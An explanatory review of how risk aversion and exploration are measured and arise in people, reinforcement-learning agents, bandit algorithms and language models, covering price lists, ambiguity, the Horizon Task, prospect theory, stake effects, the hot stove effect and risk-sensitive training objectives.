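# Risk aversion and exploration in humans and AI systems, and the design of AI decision support

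## Risk, exploration and how each is measured

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble that pays more on average. Exploration means trying an option to find out how good it is, even though a familiar option may give a better result now. Both traits affect ordinary decisions, such as whether to move savings into shares or leave a steady job for a new career. People differ in both traits, and so do AI systems, which now make such choices and advise people on them. Researchers must measure the two traits separately before they can determine how far people and AI systems differ, or what a person should want from an adviser whose leanings differ from their own.

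Kemp reported in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Gallup, August 2026) that one in five people who look for financial guidance use AI, although trust in its output is low. For *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) collected 508 risky dilemmas, not all of them financial, that 254 people drew from their own lives. One writer was thinking of paying to train for a new career but worried about wasting time and money, with a wife to consider. One AI-written reply advised going ahead without hesitation. Another advised holding off on the full change and running a controlled experiment first. The second reply is more cautious but also more exploratory, because a small trial provides information. The writer cannot tell from that reply alone whether the system tends to avoid risk or to favor testing things.

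### One lottery

A ticket with a 50% chance of paying $20, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.5 × $20 = $10, the average payoff over many such tickets. A risk-neutral chooser ranks options by expected value alone, and so prefers the ticket to any sure amount below $10. A risk-averse chooser would accept some sure amounts below $10 instead of the ticket. If a person finds a sure $8 exactly as good as the ticket, $8 is their certainty equivalent. The $2 difference between the expected value and the certainty equivalent is the risk premium, the amount the person gives up on average to avoid the uncertainty. A risk-seeking person would have a certainty equivalent above $10. The usual textbook explanation for risk aversion is that each extra dollar adds a little less satisfaction than the one before. In prospect theory, the best-known account of how people actually choose, people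 also weigh losses and probabilities unevenly.

To find a certainty equivalent, experimenters often use a price list. The lottery ticket stays the same in every row while the sure amount rises, say from $0 to $20 in steps of $1, and the chooser marks the row where they start to prefer the sure amount. For their small-stakes lotteries, Fish and colleagues calculate a score by subtracting the expected value from the certainty equivalent and dividing by the prize. The person above would score (8 − 10)/20 = −0.1, and a negative score means risk aversion. A language model gets the rows one at a time, each phrased as a request for advice from somebody choosing between two ways to receive money. The score therefore measures the risk attitude of the model's advice, which is what a user sees.

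Economists reserve the word risk for cases where the odds are known. When the odds are unknown, the uncertainty is called ambiguity, and many people dislike it in addition to any dislike of risk. In the standard example, which Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, people tend to prefer a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to the same bet on an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. They prefer the first urn even though they have no reason to think the unknown mix favours either colour.

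Experimenters separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to ambiguity by hiding the odds and changing nothing else. In *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes*, participants chose between a sure $5 and a lottery over 100 red and blue chips. On some trials they knew the exact mix. On others a grey bar covered part of it, and they knew only that at least 25 chips were red and at least 25 were blue. Someone who accepts a known 50% chance at a prize but refuses the half-hidden version is reacting to the ambiguity. *Vaccination for adults and their children* used two price lists for the same purpose, one for a lottery with an even chance of 9 or 3 yuan and one for a lottery without stated probabilities. The known lottery averages 6 yuan, so a person whose certainty equivalent is 5.25 yuan for it and 4.50 for the unknown one gives up 0.75 yuan to avoid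 the risk and another 0.75 to avoid the ambiguity.

The distinction also matters for machines. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had language models, including small open ones such as Qwen3-4B, choose between an urn with a known 50/50 mix and one with an unspecified mix. Most chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. Such a model would look strongly risk averse in a test that left the odds vague, regardless of how it behaved when the odds were known.

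### Learning what an option is worth

Unlike lotteries, most things that people choose between come without a description, so people have to learn what each is worth by trying it. Researchers study this in the laboratory with the bandit task, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A chooser faces several options, called arms, each with an unknown average payoff, and picks repeatedly, trying to collect as much as possible. Exploitation is choosing the arm that looks best so far, and exploration is choosing another one to learn about it. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) compares exploring to joining a new social group, which may turn out better or worse than the old one.

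Performance is usually measured by regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. Regret can grow indefinitely if a chooser never explores and stays with the second-best arm, and it also keeps growing if the chooser never stops trying bad arms. The right amount of exploration depends heavily on the horizon, the number of choices still to come. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) gives the example of choosing where to have dinner, in which somebody leaving town tomorrow does well to go to their favourite restaurant, while somebody staying longer has many evenings to use a discovery. Models of choice also distinguish directed exploration, which seeks out the uncertain arm for its information, from random exploration, which comes from noise in choice.

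### Three kinds of AI system

A claim such as "AI is cautious" can be checked only if we know which system it refers to, because this research covers three kinds of AI that make choices differently. A bandit algorithm is a short rule for choosing among options, called arms. It estimates the reward from each arm and uses a formula to decide when to try the others, so its designer knows exactly how it explores. A reinforcement-learning (RL) agent learns from reward which actions to take, often over long sequences of situations. As Fox, Dan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Exploration*, its goal is normally to maximize expected total reward, which is risk neutral. Designers can choose a different goal. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), a single parameter made trained agents risk averse at negative values and more risk seeking as it rose. A language model learns from text, and its makers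 then adjust it to act as an assistant. Nobody writes its risk attitude down as a formula, so researchers measure it much as they measure a person's, by asking it questions. Fish and colleagues did this with 54 models from six companies, released between January 2025 and July 2026.

### A box worth opening once

The two traits are easy to confuse. Suppose a chooser can take a sure 7 or open an unknown box. The box is equally likely to be a type that always pays 12 or a type that always pays 0. If there is only one round, the box pays 6 on average, which is less than the sure 7. A risk-neutral chooser would also refuse the box, so refusing it is not evidence of risk aversion.

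Now suppose there are ten rounds, and the chooser can open the box in the first round and then keep whichever option is better. Half the time the box pays 12 in every round, for a total of 120. Half the time it pays 0, and the chooser takes the sure 7 in the nine remaining rounds, for a total of 63. The average is 91.5, against 70 for taking the sure 7 ten times. Compared with the sure 7, opening the box earns 1 less on average in the first round but 2.5 more in each later round, because there is an even chance of earning 5 more. Opening it therefore gives a higher average total even with only two rounds. Over ten rounds, a chooser who always refuses the box has a regret of 50 if it was good and 0 if it was bad, an average of 25. A chooser who opens the box first and then keeps the better option has an average regret of 3.5.

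A chooser who refuses to open the box over ten rounds is probably treating each round as if it were the last. Risk aversion could also explain the refusal in principle, because opening the box swaps a sure 70 for an even gamble between 63 and 120. But this explanation is less plausible, since preferring the 70 would imply a risk premium of at least 21.5 for a gamble whose worst result is only 7 below the sure amount.

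The calculation also assumes that the box pays the same amount every round. If a new coin flip decided each time whether it paid 12 or 0, trying it once would reveal nothing about the next round, and a risk-neutral chooser who knew this would refuse the box in all ten rounds.

A more risk-averse chooser does not always explore less. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (2025) analyses a model in which the familiar option is itself uncertain, so an option that seems sure to yield 7 might yield 2. There, risk aversion raises the value of exploring, because exploration lets the chooser avoid committing to the familiar option when it is bad. Risk aversion and a tendency to explore can also occur in the same person. *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* describes an earlier experiment in which highly anxious people had a stronger preference for costly information and, independently,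 a weaker preference for high-variance outcomes.

### What a safe choice may reflect

An observer who sees only the refusal has at least five explanations to choose from, and each needs its own comparison.

| Possible reason for the safe choice | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Known odds and a single round, with a sure amount that rises row by row |
| Dislike of ambiguity | The same prize with the odds shown and with the odds hidden |
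| Too little exploration | Several rounds in which an early look at the unknown option pays for itself |
| A short horizon | The same first choice with one round left and with several |
| Noise | The same question twice, and price lists that lean in both directions |

The standard design for measuring the effect of the horizon is the Horizon Task, which Wang and Wilson used with two slot machines. Participants first make four choices that the experimenter dictates, which show them either two payoffs from each machine or three from one and one from the other. They then choose freely, either once or six times. The analysis uses only the first free choice, because up to that point the short and long games differ only in the number of choices left. The experimenter dictates the early choices because people left to themselves sample the better machine more often. The machine they know least then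 tends to be the one that looks worst, so an observer cannot tell whether they avoid it because it is unfamiliar or because it seems to pay less.

Warren, Wilson and colleagues (2017) write in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* that games with one free choice provide a baseline for each person's attitude to ambiguity and general variability. Participants in their drug trial picked the option with the lower expected payoff in 33% of games with one free choice and 39% of games with six. Only the extra six percentage points therefore appear to be a response to the longer horizon.

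Subtracting exploration in short games from exploration in long games can hide how much people explore overall. When Witte and colleagues looked at the two separately, they found that people avoided the less familiar arm in short games and avoided it less in long ones. In a different task, with four arms whose payoffs drifted constantly, participants again avoided uncertain arms and earned less reward as a result. In the Horizon Task with the payoffs Witte and colleagues used, trying the lesser-known arm never changed which arm looked better, so participants lost nothing by skipping it. A test can show that people explore too little only if exploring more would have increased their reward. Effort may also matter. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people generally sampled options they were unsure about but turned to familiar ones when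 overall uncertainty was especially high, and interprets this as a way to limit the effort of deliberating.

Random mistakes in a price list often don't cancel out, so they can bias measures of risk aversion. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) tested this in a large sample of the Danish population in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*. In their working paper, they explain the bias with two people, Ann and Beth, who have the same attitude to risk, except that Beth makes mistakes. In a ten-row list where Ann takes the safe option twice, Beth has eight chances to choose the safe option by mistake and two to choose the risky one. If she slips in one row out of ten, she averages 2.6 safe choices and looks more risk averse than Ann. In a list where Ann takes the safe option eight times, Beth averages 7.4 and looks less risk averse. Among the Danish participants, one list made people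 of lower cognitive ability appear more risk averse and another made them appear less so. Once the statistical model let error rates vary with ability, there was no significant relation between ability and risk aversion. Andersson and colleagues propose using several lists that bias results in different directions and modeling the errors explicitly.

A more direct method is to give people the same choice twice. Wang and Wilson repeated each game several minutes later without telling the participants. Someone following a fixed rule would make the same choice both times. Someone who took the worse-looking arm at random 30% of the time would choose differently the second time in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs. Participants fell between these two cases. At least 14% of the variability that researchers had been counting as random exploration followed from what participants saw on the screen, which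 leaves up to 86% as possible noise. Even that noise may not be exploration. Fox and colleagues cite a bandit study in which most choices of a lower-valued arm came from imprecision in people's calculations.

Tests of language models need similar precautions. Fish and colleagues ask each model every lottery question at least ten times, swapping the order of the two options in half of the repetitions. Their main analysis excludes models that perform the tasks too poorly or answer too erratically for their scores to be informative. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) treats risk aversion in a model as a bias toward safer options even when their expected value is substantially lower. Each of its questions includes an answer that is wrong for reasons unrelated to risk. Choosing that answer indicates confusion, which a two-option test could have recorded as caution.

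Even well-designed tasks give only rough measurements of individual people. Witte and colleagues tested 175 participants twice, six weeks apart, and compared the two sets of scores on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. Consistency for the exploration scores was 0.1 to 0.3 in the Horizon Task and about 0.5 in the two other bandit tasks. A cruder measure, how often a person switched arms, was more consistent, at 0.56 to 0.69. If a human or machine adviser tailored its suggestions to a user's exploration score from a single session, the tailoring would largely reflect chance.

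## How people respond to risk

People are usually risk averse when they stand to gain, but they often seek risk when the gain is unlikely or when every option involves a loss. Kahneman and Tversky proposed an account of both patterns in *Prospect theory* (1979) and revised it in 1992. The older expected utility theory assumed that people judge each outcome by the total wealth it would leave them with and weight it by its probability, and prospect theory changes both assumptions.

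### Values and weights

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current position. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured the effect with 25 graduate students, using pairs of gambles in which both outcomes were equally likely. In one pair, the first gamble would lose $20 or win $50, and the second would lose $50 or win a larger prize. The typical student found the two equally attractive when the prize was $112, so an extra $62 in winnings was needed to make up for an extra $30 in losses. In another pair, every fixed amount was $70 higher, so the first gamble paid $50 or $120 and the second paid $20 or a larger prize. With no chance of losing money, the typical student needed a prize of $149, only $29 extra to make up for the same $30 drop.

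Tversky and Kahneman fitted three formulas to the students' choices:

- A gain of x has the value x^0.88.
- A loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88.
- A probability p has the weight p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra dollar count for slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to matter more than a gain of the same size. The third formula raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. For gains, it gives a 5% chance a weight of 0.13, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 95% chance 0.79. These parameters are medians, and individual students differed. For gambles with many outcomes, the 1992 version applies the formula to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, which prevents it from ranking a plainly worse gamble above a better one.

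For a 50% chance of winning $100, and otherwise nothing, the value of the prize is 100^0.88, or about 57.5. Multiplying by the weight of 0.42 gives 24.2. The predicted certainty equivalent is the sure amount with that same value, which is 24.2^(1/0.88), or about $37. The students' median was $36, well below the expected value of $50. The falling value of extra dollars explains only part of this gap. The 0.88 exponent alone would lower the certainty equivalent to about $45, and the distorted odds alone would lower it to $42.

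### When people seek risk

The same formulas predict risk seeking in some gambles. The table compares them with the students' median answers for gambles over $100.

| Gamble | Expected value | Formula | Students' median | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 | Risk averse |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 | Risk seeking |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 | Risk seeking |
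| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Risk averse |

The second row resembles buying a lottery ticket, and the fourth resembles buying insurance for more than the average claim. In the third row, students preferred the gamble to a sure loss of $90, although the gamble loses $95 on average. Tversky and Kahneman call these four preferences the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four. "People are risk averse" is therefore a fair summary for likely gains and unlikely losses, but wrong for unlikely gains and likely losses.

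People are again cautious when a gamble mixes gains and losses. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the typical student wanted an even chance of winning $202. The formulas are less accurate here. With the median parameters, they predict about $274. They are also unreliable for very small probabilities, which people may either greatly exaggerate or ignore.

### Real money and larger stakes

Tversky and Kahneman paid each student $25 regardless of their choices. They defended this by saying that paid and unpaid participants had behaved similarly in earlier experiments. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested whether this holds when the sums are large.

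Holt and Laury's price list has ten rows, each offering a choice between two lotteries. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both options have a 10% chance of the higher prize in the first row, and this chance rises by ten percentage points per row to 100% in the last. Option A has the higher expected value in the first four rows, though by only $0.16 in the fourth, and option B does in the other six. A risk-neutral person therefore chooses A four times. They gave the list to 212 people, mostly students but also some business school faculty. About two thirds chose A more than four times, roughly a quarter chose it exactly four times, and 8% chose it fewer than four times.

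The average was 5.2 safe choices at these stakes. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 and 90 and paid them in cash, it rose to 6.0, 6.8 and 7.2. When the same prizes were hypothetical, the averages were 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3. Only 18 people faced the largest stakes, and six of them stayed with A until the last row, where B was certain to pay its top prize. In the row before that, they chose A, which guaranteed at least $144, over a 90% chance of $346.50 and a 10% chance of $9.

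Harrison and colleagues objected that people had always faced the small stakes first, so the order of the tasks might have caused some of the increase. Holt and Laury (2005) replied in *New Data without Order Effects* by giving separate groups one list each. Multiplying real prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7, while multiplying hypothetical prizes by 20 raised it only from 5.6 to 5.7. Tversky and Kahneman's view of payment therefore held for small sums but not for large ones.

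This is also a problem for the 1992 formulas. Under them, multiplying every prize by 20 multiplies every certainty equivalent by 20, so the larger prizes shouldn't make anyone switch rows. That matches what people did with imaginary money, but with real money they became more cautious. Formulas fitted to unpaid answers therefore probably understate how cautious people are with large sums.

### Odds learned from experience

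In all these experiments, participants read the odds before choosing. People often have no such description, and then they tend to treat rare events quite differently. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a parent and a doctor who disagree about a vaccine. The parent has read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. The doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children, and has probably never seen a seizure follow.

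To test the difference, Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, seeing one outcome per press. They then made one choice that counted. The table shows three of the six problems. Amounts are in points, which the experimenters converted into money.

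| Choice | Rare event | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or a sure 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32, or a sure 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

Sampling made people take more risk when the rare event was bad and less when it was good. In both cases they chose as if the rare event mattered less than its probability warranted, the reverse of what prospect theory describes. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Barron and Erev had found a similar effect in 2003 with people who learned by choosing repeatedly and seeing what they earned. In their version of the first problem, 63% chose the gamble, compared with 20% in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, where people read the odds.

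Much of the gap comes from how little people sample. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times in total per problem, and small samples tend to miss rare events. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of a prize, they will see the prize twice on average, but about 392 of them will see it once or never, and only about 323 will see it three times or more. In the second problem above, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the 32. What people saw also affected what they chose. Only 23% chose the option with a rare prize when the prize had turned up less often than its probability implied, compared with 58% when it had turned up at least as often as expected.

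On this explanation, people may weigh their evidence sensibly but be misled by unrepresentative samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, credit that argument to Fox and Hadar (2006), but maintain that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains. Advice that shows people the outcomes they missed should fix the problem if unlucky samples are the only cause, but may not be enough if people also discount rare events they have seen. When every trial has real consequences, an unlucky start can also lead people to abandon a risky option before they learn its true value.

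### How stable the trait is

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking. When their students valued the same gamble in successive sessions some days apart, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a 2025 study of uncertainty measures, gives 0.8 as a level that supports a measure's reliability. Students who were more cautious than others about gains also tended to be bolder about losses.

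Frey and colleagues reached a different answer in 2017 by looking well beyond lotteries, using 39 measures that included questionnaires about people's attitudes, reports of how often they did risky things, and laboratory tasks. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, a single general factor captured 61% of the variation that their statistical model explained. Seven narrower factors covered areas such as health, traffic and finance, with a separate one for choices among lotteries. The general factor was also stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months in the 109 people tested twice.

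The laboratory tasks did much worse. Many gave inconsistent scores over time, and scores from different tasks agreed poorly. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* describes a substantial gap in Frey and colleagues' data between what people report about themselves and what they do in such tasks. So people seem to have a fairly lasting general attitude to risk, but a single lottery task is a poor way to measure it. A person's score on a price list is weak evidence about how they drive or look after their health.

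Part of the reason may be that the two kinds of measure capture different things. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni and colleagues (2025) distinguish measures of attitude from measures of behaviour. They combined 358 measures from 579,114 respondents and found that stability over time depends on the kind of measure. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found that people with better working memory or numeracy described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. Behavioural tasks showed no such link on average, and results varied widely with how the task presented the choices.

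### Guesses, slips and caution

Andersson and colleagues showed with Danish price lists that mistakes can also look like a preference. Chavez, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, in which 2,204 Chinese fifth graders answered six price lists for real prizes. In *When kids pick between gambles, what looks like risk aversion*, Dolan (2026) illustrates this kind of question with a choice between 50 tokens for sure and an even chance of 20 or 200.

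The researchers' model treats each answer as either a guess or an imperfect attempt to choose the better option. If a child guesses at rate g and chooses the gamble with probability P when not guessing, the overall chance of choosing the gamble is (1 − g) × P + g/2. A child who guesses 15% of the time and never otherwise gambles will pick the gamble in 7.5% of questions. Chavez and colleagues estimated that children guessed on about 13% to 16% of choices. They also allowed each child's errors to be related across questions, because some children were consistently more careless than others.

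Accounting for errors and psychological traits raised the estimates of children's risk aversion in Dolan's article, although its headline suggests that much of their apparent risk aversion was really something else. With the standard formula for the value of money, the estimate rose from 0.845 to 0.970 for boys and from 0.946 to 0.970 for girls. In Dolan's example, where the gamble averages 110 tokens, the first estimates imply certainty equivalents of about 71 tokens for boys and 66 for girls, and the second imply about 65 for both. Errors had made the boys look less cautious than they were and created an apparent gender gap. Adding only guessing to the simplest model left the boys' estimate almost unchanged at 0.843, while linking each child's errors across questions raised it to 0.939.

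Even the corrected figures depend on the formula used to estimate risk aversion. When Chavez and colleagues let risk aversion vary with the size of the prize, the estimates fell to 0.862 for boys and 0.669 for girls, making boys the more cautious group. In the paper's 2026 version, Chavez Padilla, Feng and colleagues report that girls are less risk averse than boys for small gambles and more risk averse for large ones. The children were risk averse under every version of the model, but the degree of risk aversion, and which group was more risk averse, depended on assumptions that cannot be inferred from the raw choices.

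### What a fair comparison with machines needs

A comparison of risk aversion in people and AI systems has to use the same stakes for both. A language model that answers a lottery question doesn't receive the prize, so the closest human equivalent is someone answering a hypothetical question. Holt and Laury's results suggest that people playing for large cash prizes would look more cautious because of the real money alone.

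Tests of people and models also have to use the same format. A test that offers people likely gains and a model likely losses could find opposite attitudes even if both followed prospect theory exactly. Any price list should have the same layout for both, because random errors can introduce bias. The test should also match whose money is at stake. Fish and colleagues ask language models to advise somebody else, so the matching human task is also to give advice.

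Finally, people and AI agents need the same information if their choices are to be compared. If people read the odds while an agent learns them by trial and error, the difference between description and experience could explain the whole result. Even if both learn from experience, they may see different samples, so a careful experiment would show them the same outcomes in the same order.

Using prospect theory in place of human participants does not avoid these problems. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) trained agents with a version of the theory so that they would act more like a human user. *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk* (Velez, 2026) used the 1992 parameters to build an agent that represents average human behaviour. The agent had to cross a grid beside a cliff, with a 10% chance at each step that wind would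 push it towards the edge. It took the safest path 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a language model, while an ordinary RL agent favoured a middle path. But no people crossed the grid, and the parameters came from 25 students who read the odds of simple gambles. Someone who learned the grid by trial and error instead might well underweight the rare fall and walk closer to the edge.

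## Why reinforcement-learning agents can be neutral, cautious or bold

RL agents are usually trained to maximize average payoff, which gives them no reason to prefer a safe option over a risky one with the same average. Many are cautious anyway, and some are bold. Sometimes their designers intended this, but it can also result from how an agent learns or from limits on its resources.

### A goal that ignores spread

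The standard goal is to maximize expected discounted reward:

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward at the third step counts for about 90% of what it would at the first.

Only the average matters in this formula. A sure 0.5, a fair gamble between 0 and 1, and a fair gamble between −100 and 101 all score 0.5. In the terms of *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021), the agent's certainty equivalent for an uncertain future is its expected value.

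An agent that maximizes expected reward is neutral to risk in reward, but not necessarily in money. Suppose a trading agent's reward is the square root of its profit. An equal chance of $0 or $100 then has an expected reward of 5, the same as a sure $25. The gamble's average profit is $50, so the agent is risk averse in dollars.

Many agents estimate an option's average payoff by moving their estimate part of the way towards each payoff they receive. If an agent moves it 10% of the way, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a payoff of 1 and falls to 0.45 after a payoff of 0. Over many draws these corrections balance out and the estimate stays close to the true average, but only if the agent keeps drawing from that option.

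### How learning alone produces caution

A purely greedy learner always takes the option with the higher average payoff so far. In this example, it chooses between a sure 0.5 and a fair gamble that pays 0 or 1, starting with the gamble and staying with it when the averages are tied. Once losses exceed wins, the gamble's average drops below 0.5 and the learner switches to the sure payoff. It then gets no more information about the gamble, so its estimate stays low and it never goes back.

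Half of such learners leave the gamble after the first draw. About 25% still choose it after 10 draws, 8% after 100 and 2.5% after 1,000. The gap between wins and losses is a random walk, which reaches any given value with probability one, so every learner eventually leaves. An observer would see a strong preference for the sure payoff, although each learner only compared averages and the two options were equally good.

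The same habit loses reward when the gamble is better. If the gamble wins 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.6, yet two thirds of greedy learners will still abandon it for good. But a learner who overrates a bad gamble after a lucky start will correct the mistake, because they keep drawing from it and see more of its results.

Practical algorithms usually leave some room to retry options that have done badly. One of the most common, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking option most of the time but picks at random in a small share ε of rounds, so it keeps returning to the gamble. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove that ε-greedy can still become cautious.

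An ε-greedy algorithm corrects low estimates of a gamble much more slowly than high ones. Suppose it chooses between a gamble and a sure payoff, and picks at random in 2% of rounds (ε = 2%). It then takes the gamble in 99% of rounds while the gamble looks better and in 1% of rounds while it looks worse. If an estimate needs ten more draws from the gamble to correct, that takes about ten rounds when the estimate is too high and about 1,000 when it is too low. At any given moment, the algorithm is therefore likely to have a low estimate of the gamble and to be taking the sure payoff.

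Haupt and Narayanan call this emergent risk aversion, because nobody designed the algorithm to avoid variance. They prove that the probability of choosing the sure option approaches one under these conditions:

- Random choices become rarer but never die out too quickly. Formally, ε shrinks to zero while its sum over all rounds is infinite, as when ε is 1/t in round t.
- No other option has a higher average than the sure one.
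- The payoffs of the other options are continuous and symmetric around their averages, or take two equally likely values.

In simulations, the caution also appeared with lopsided payoffs. When the best options all had some variance, the algorithm favoured the steadier ones but didn't choose them exclusively. For a long time, it even favoured a sure 0 over a gamble that averaged 0.1. The algorithm finds the better option with enough rounds, but a lender or an online shop may make many decisions before then. Haupt and Narayanan warn that a lending algorithm of this kind could turn down applicants from groups with more variable credit histories, even if those applicants were as likely to repay as others. They infer this from the mathematics and did not study real loans.

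They propose two corrections. The first gives more weight to payoffs from options that the algorithm was unlikely to choose, by dividing each payoff by the square root of the probability of choosing that option. A payoff from an option with a 1% chance of being chosen is therefore multiplied by ten. This restores neutrality between a certain payoff of zero and a gamble that averages zero, as long as exploration declines slowly enough. It failed in simulations when exploration fell too fast or when a third option was available. Dividing by the probability itself, which removes the bias in the estimates, made the algorithm risk seeking.

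The second correction adds a bonus to the estimate of any option that the algorithm has rarely tried. In round t, an option that has been tried N times gets a bonus of ρ × √(ln t / N), where ρ sets the degree of optimism. With ρ = 2, after 1,000 rounds, an option tried 10 times gets a bonus of 1.66 and one tried 990 times gets 0.17. The algorithm therefore soon returns to a rarely tried option, even if its first results were poor. This works for any number of equally good options, provided ρ is large enough. In the simulations, a ρ of 2 was sufficient and 0.02 was not.

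### The hot stove effect in people

The human counterpart is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argued that people and organizations can look risk averse and resistant to change simply because they repeat what has worked. They give options that start badly no chance to recover, which biases them most against risky and unfamiliar options. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the effect, but also means staying longer with options that really are bad.

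This can happen even when people don't give up on an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) describes a learner who draws twice from an option with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two draws average above 0, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average after ten more draws, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after one more. Across all learners, the final estimate averages −0.14, and 59% of learners underestimate the true value. With a standard deviation of 5, the average estimate is −0.71. The more an option varies, the more learners underrate it on average, which looks like risk aversion from the outside.

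Ideal reasoning reduces this problem but does not remove it. Denrell shows that learners who start with accurate expectations and update them by the rules of probability are right on average. But if they sample the option more after a good start, most of them will still underestimate it, while a minority will overestimate it by enough to balance the average.

Denrell cites experiments on risk taking and field data on company executives as evidence for the hot stove effect in people. The effect could also plausibly explain some of the caution people show when they learn odds from experience. Researchers could distinguish it from a real dislike of risk by showing people what the option they passed up would have paid. People's estimates would then keep improving whatever they chose, which would remove the hot stove effect but not a dislike of variance.

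### Setting a risk attitude on purpose

Designers who want caution can build it into the goal. A common choice is exponential utility, which Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) use in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. It replaces the expected value of the total reward R with

(1/β) × ln E[e^(βR)]

The agent is risk-averse when β is negative and risk-seeking when β is positive. For small β, the formula gives approximately the average plus β/2 times the variance, so it approaches the ordinary average as β approaches zero. A gamble with equal chances of paying 0 or 1 has an average of 0.5, but its certainty equivalent is 0.38 at β = −1 and 0.62 at β = 1.

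The effect of β depends on the units of reward. If the prize rises from 1 to 10 with β still at −1, the certainty equivalent is only 0.69, although the gamble's average payoff is now 5. People in Holt and Laury's experiments also became more cautious as real stakes rose, but far less sharply. Training with this objective can also be numerically unstable, a problem that Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025) address in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*.

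A simpler method, which Delétang and colleagues trace to Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), changes how the agent learns, so that it adjusts its estimates more when an outcome is worse than expected than when it is better. If the agent shrinks upward corrections by 20% and enlarges downward ones by 20%, its estimate for the fair gamble settles at 0.4 instead of 0.5. At 0.4, upward corrections are proportional to 0.6 × 0.8 and downward ones to 0.4 × 1.2, which are equal.

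Other goals focus on bad outcomes. An agent with a quantile goal might rank options by the result they beat 90% of the time. A tail goal, usually called conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages the worst 10% of results. Consider a gamble that loses 10 with a 10% chance and otherwise wins 2. Its average is 0.8, but its CVaR is −10. Raising the prize from 2 to 100 would leave the CVaR at −10, so an agent using CVaR would still prefer a sure payoff of zero.

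This can make tail goals too conservative, as *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* also warns. But that 2026 paper reports that caution helped in one simulated maze. Agents succeeded 38% of the time with the ordinary goal, 44% with exponential utility and 54% with a tail goal, although the tail-goal result varied a lot across five training runs. These agents learned from recorded data, and a cautious goal can keep such an agent from acting on a high but unreliable estimate.

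People tend to avoid risk when gains are likely and seek it when losses are likely, and an agent with a single setting for caution or boldness can't reproduce this pattern. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) sets out a framework meant to capture such mixed preferences. Goals based on prospect theory, like those Ramasubramanian and colleagues use, capture them by applying the theory's values and weights to the agent's rewards.

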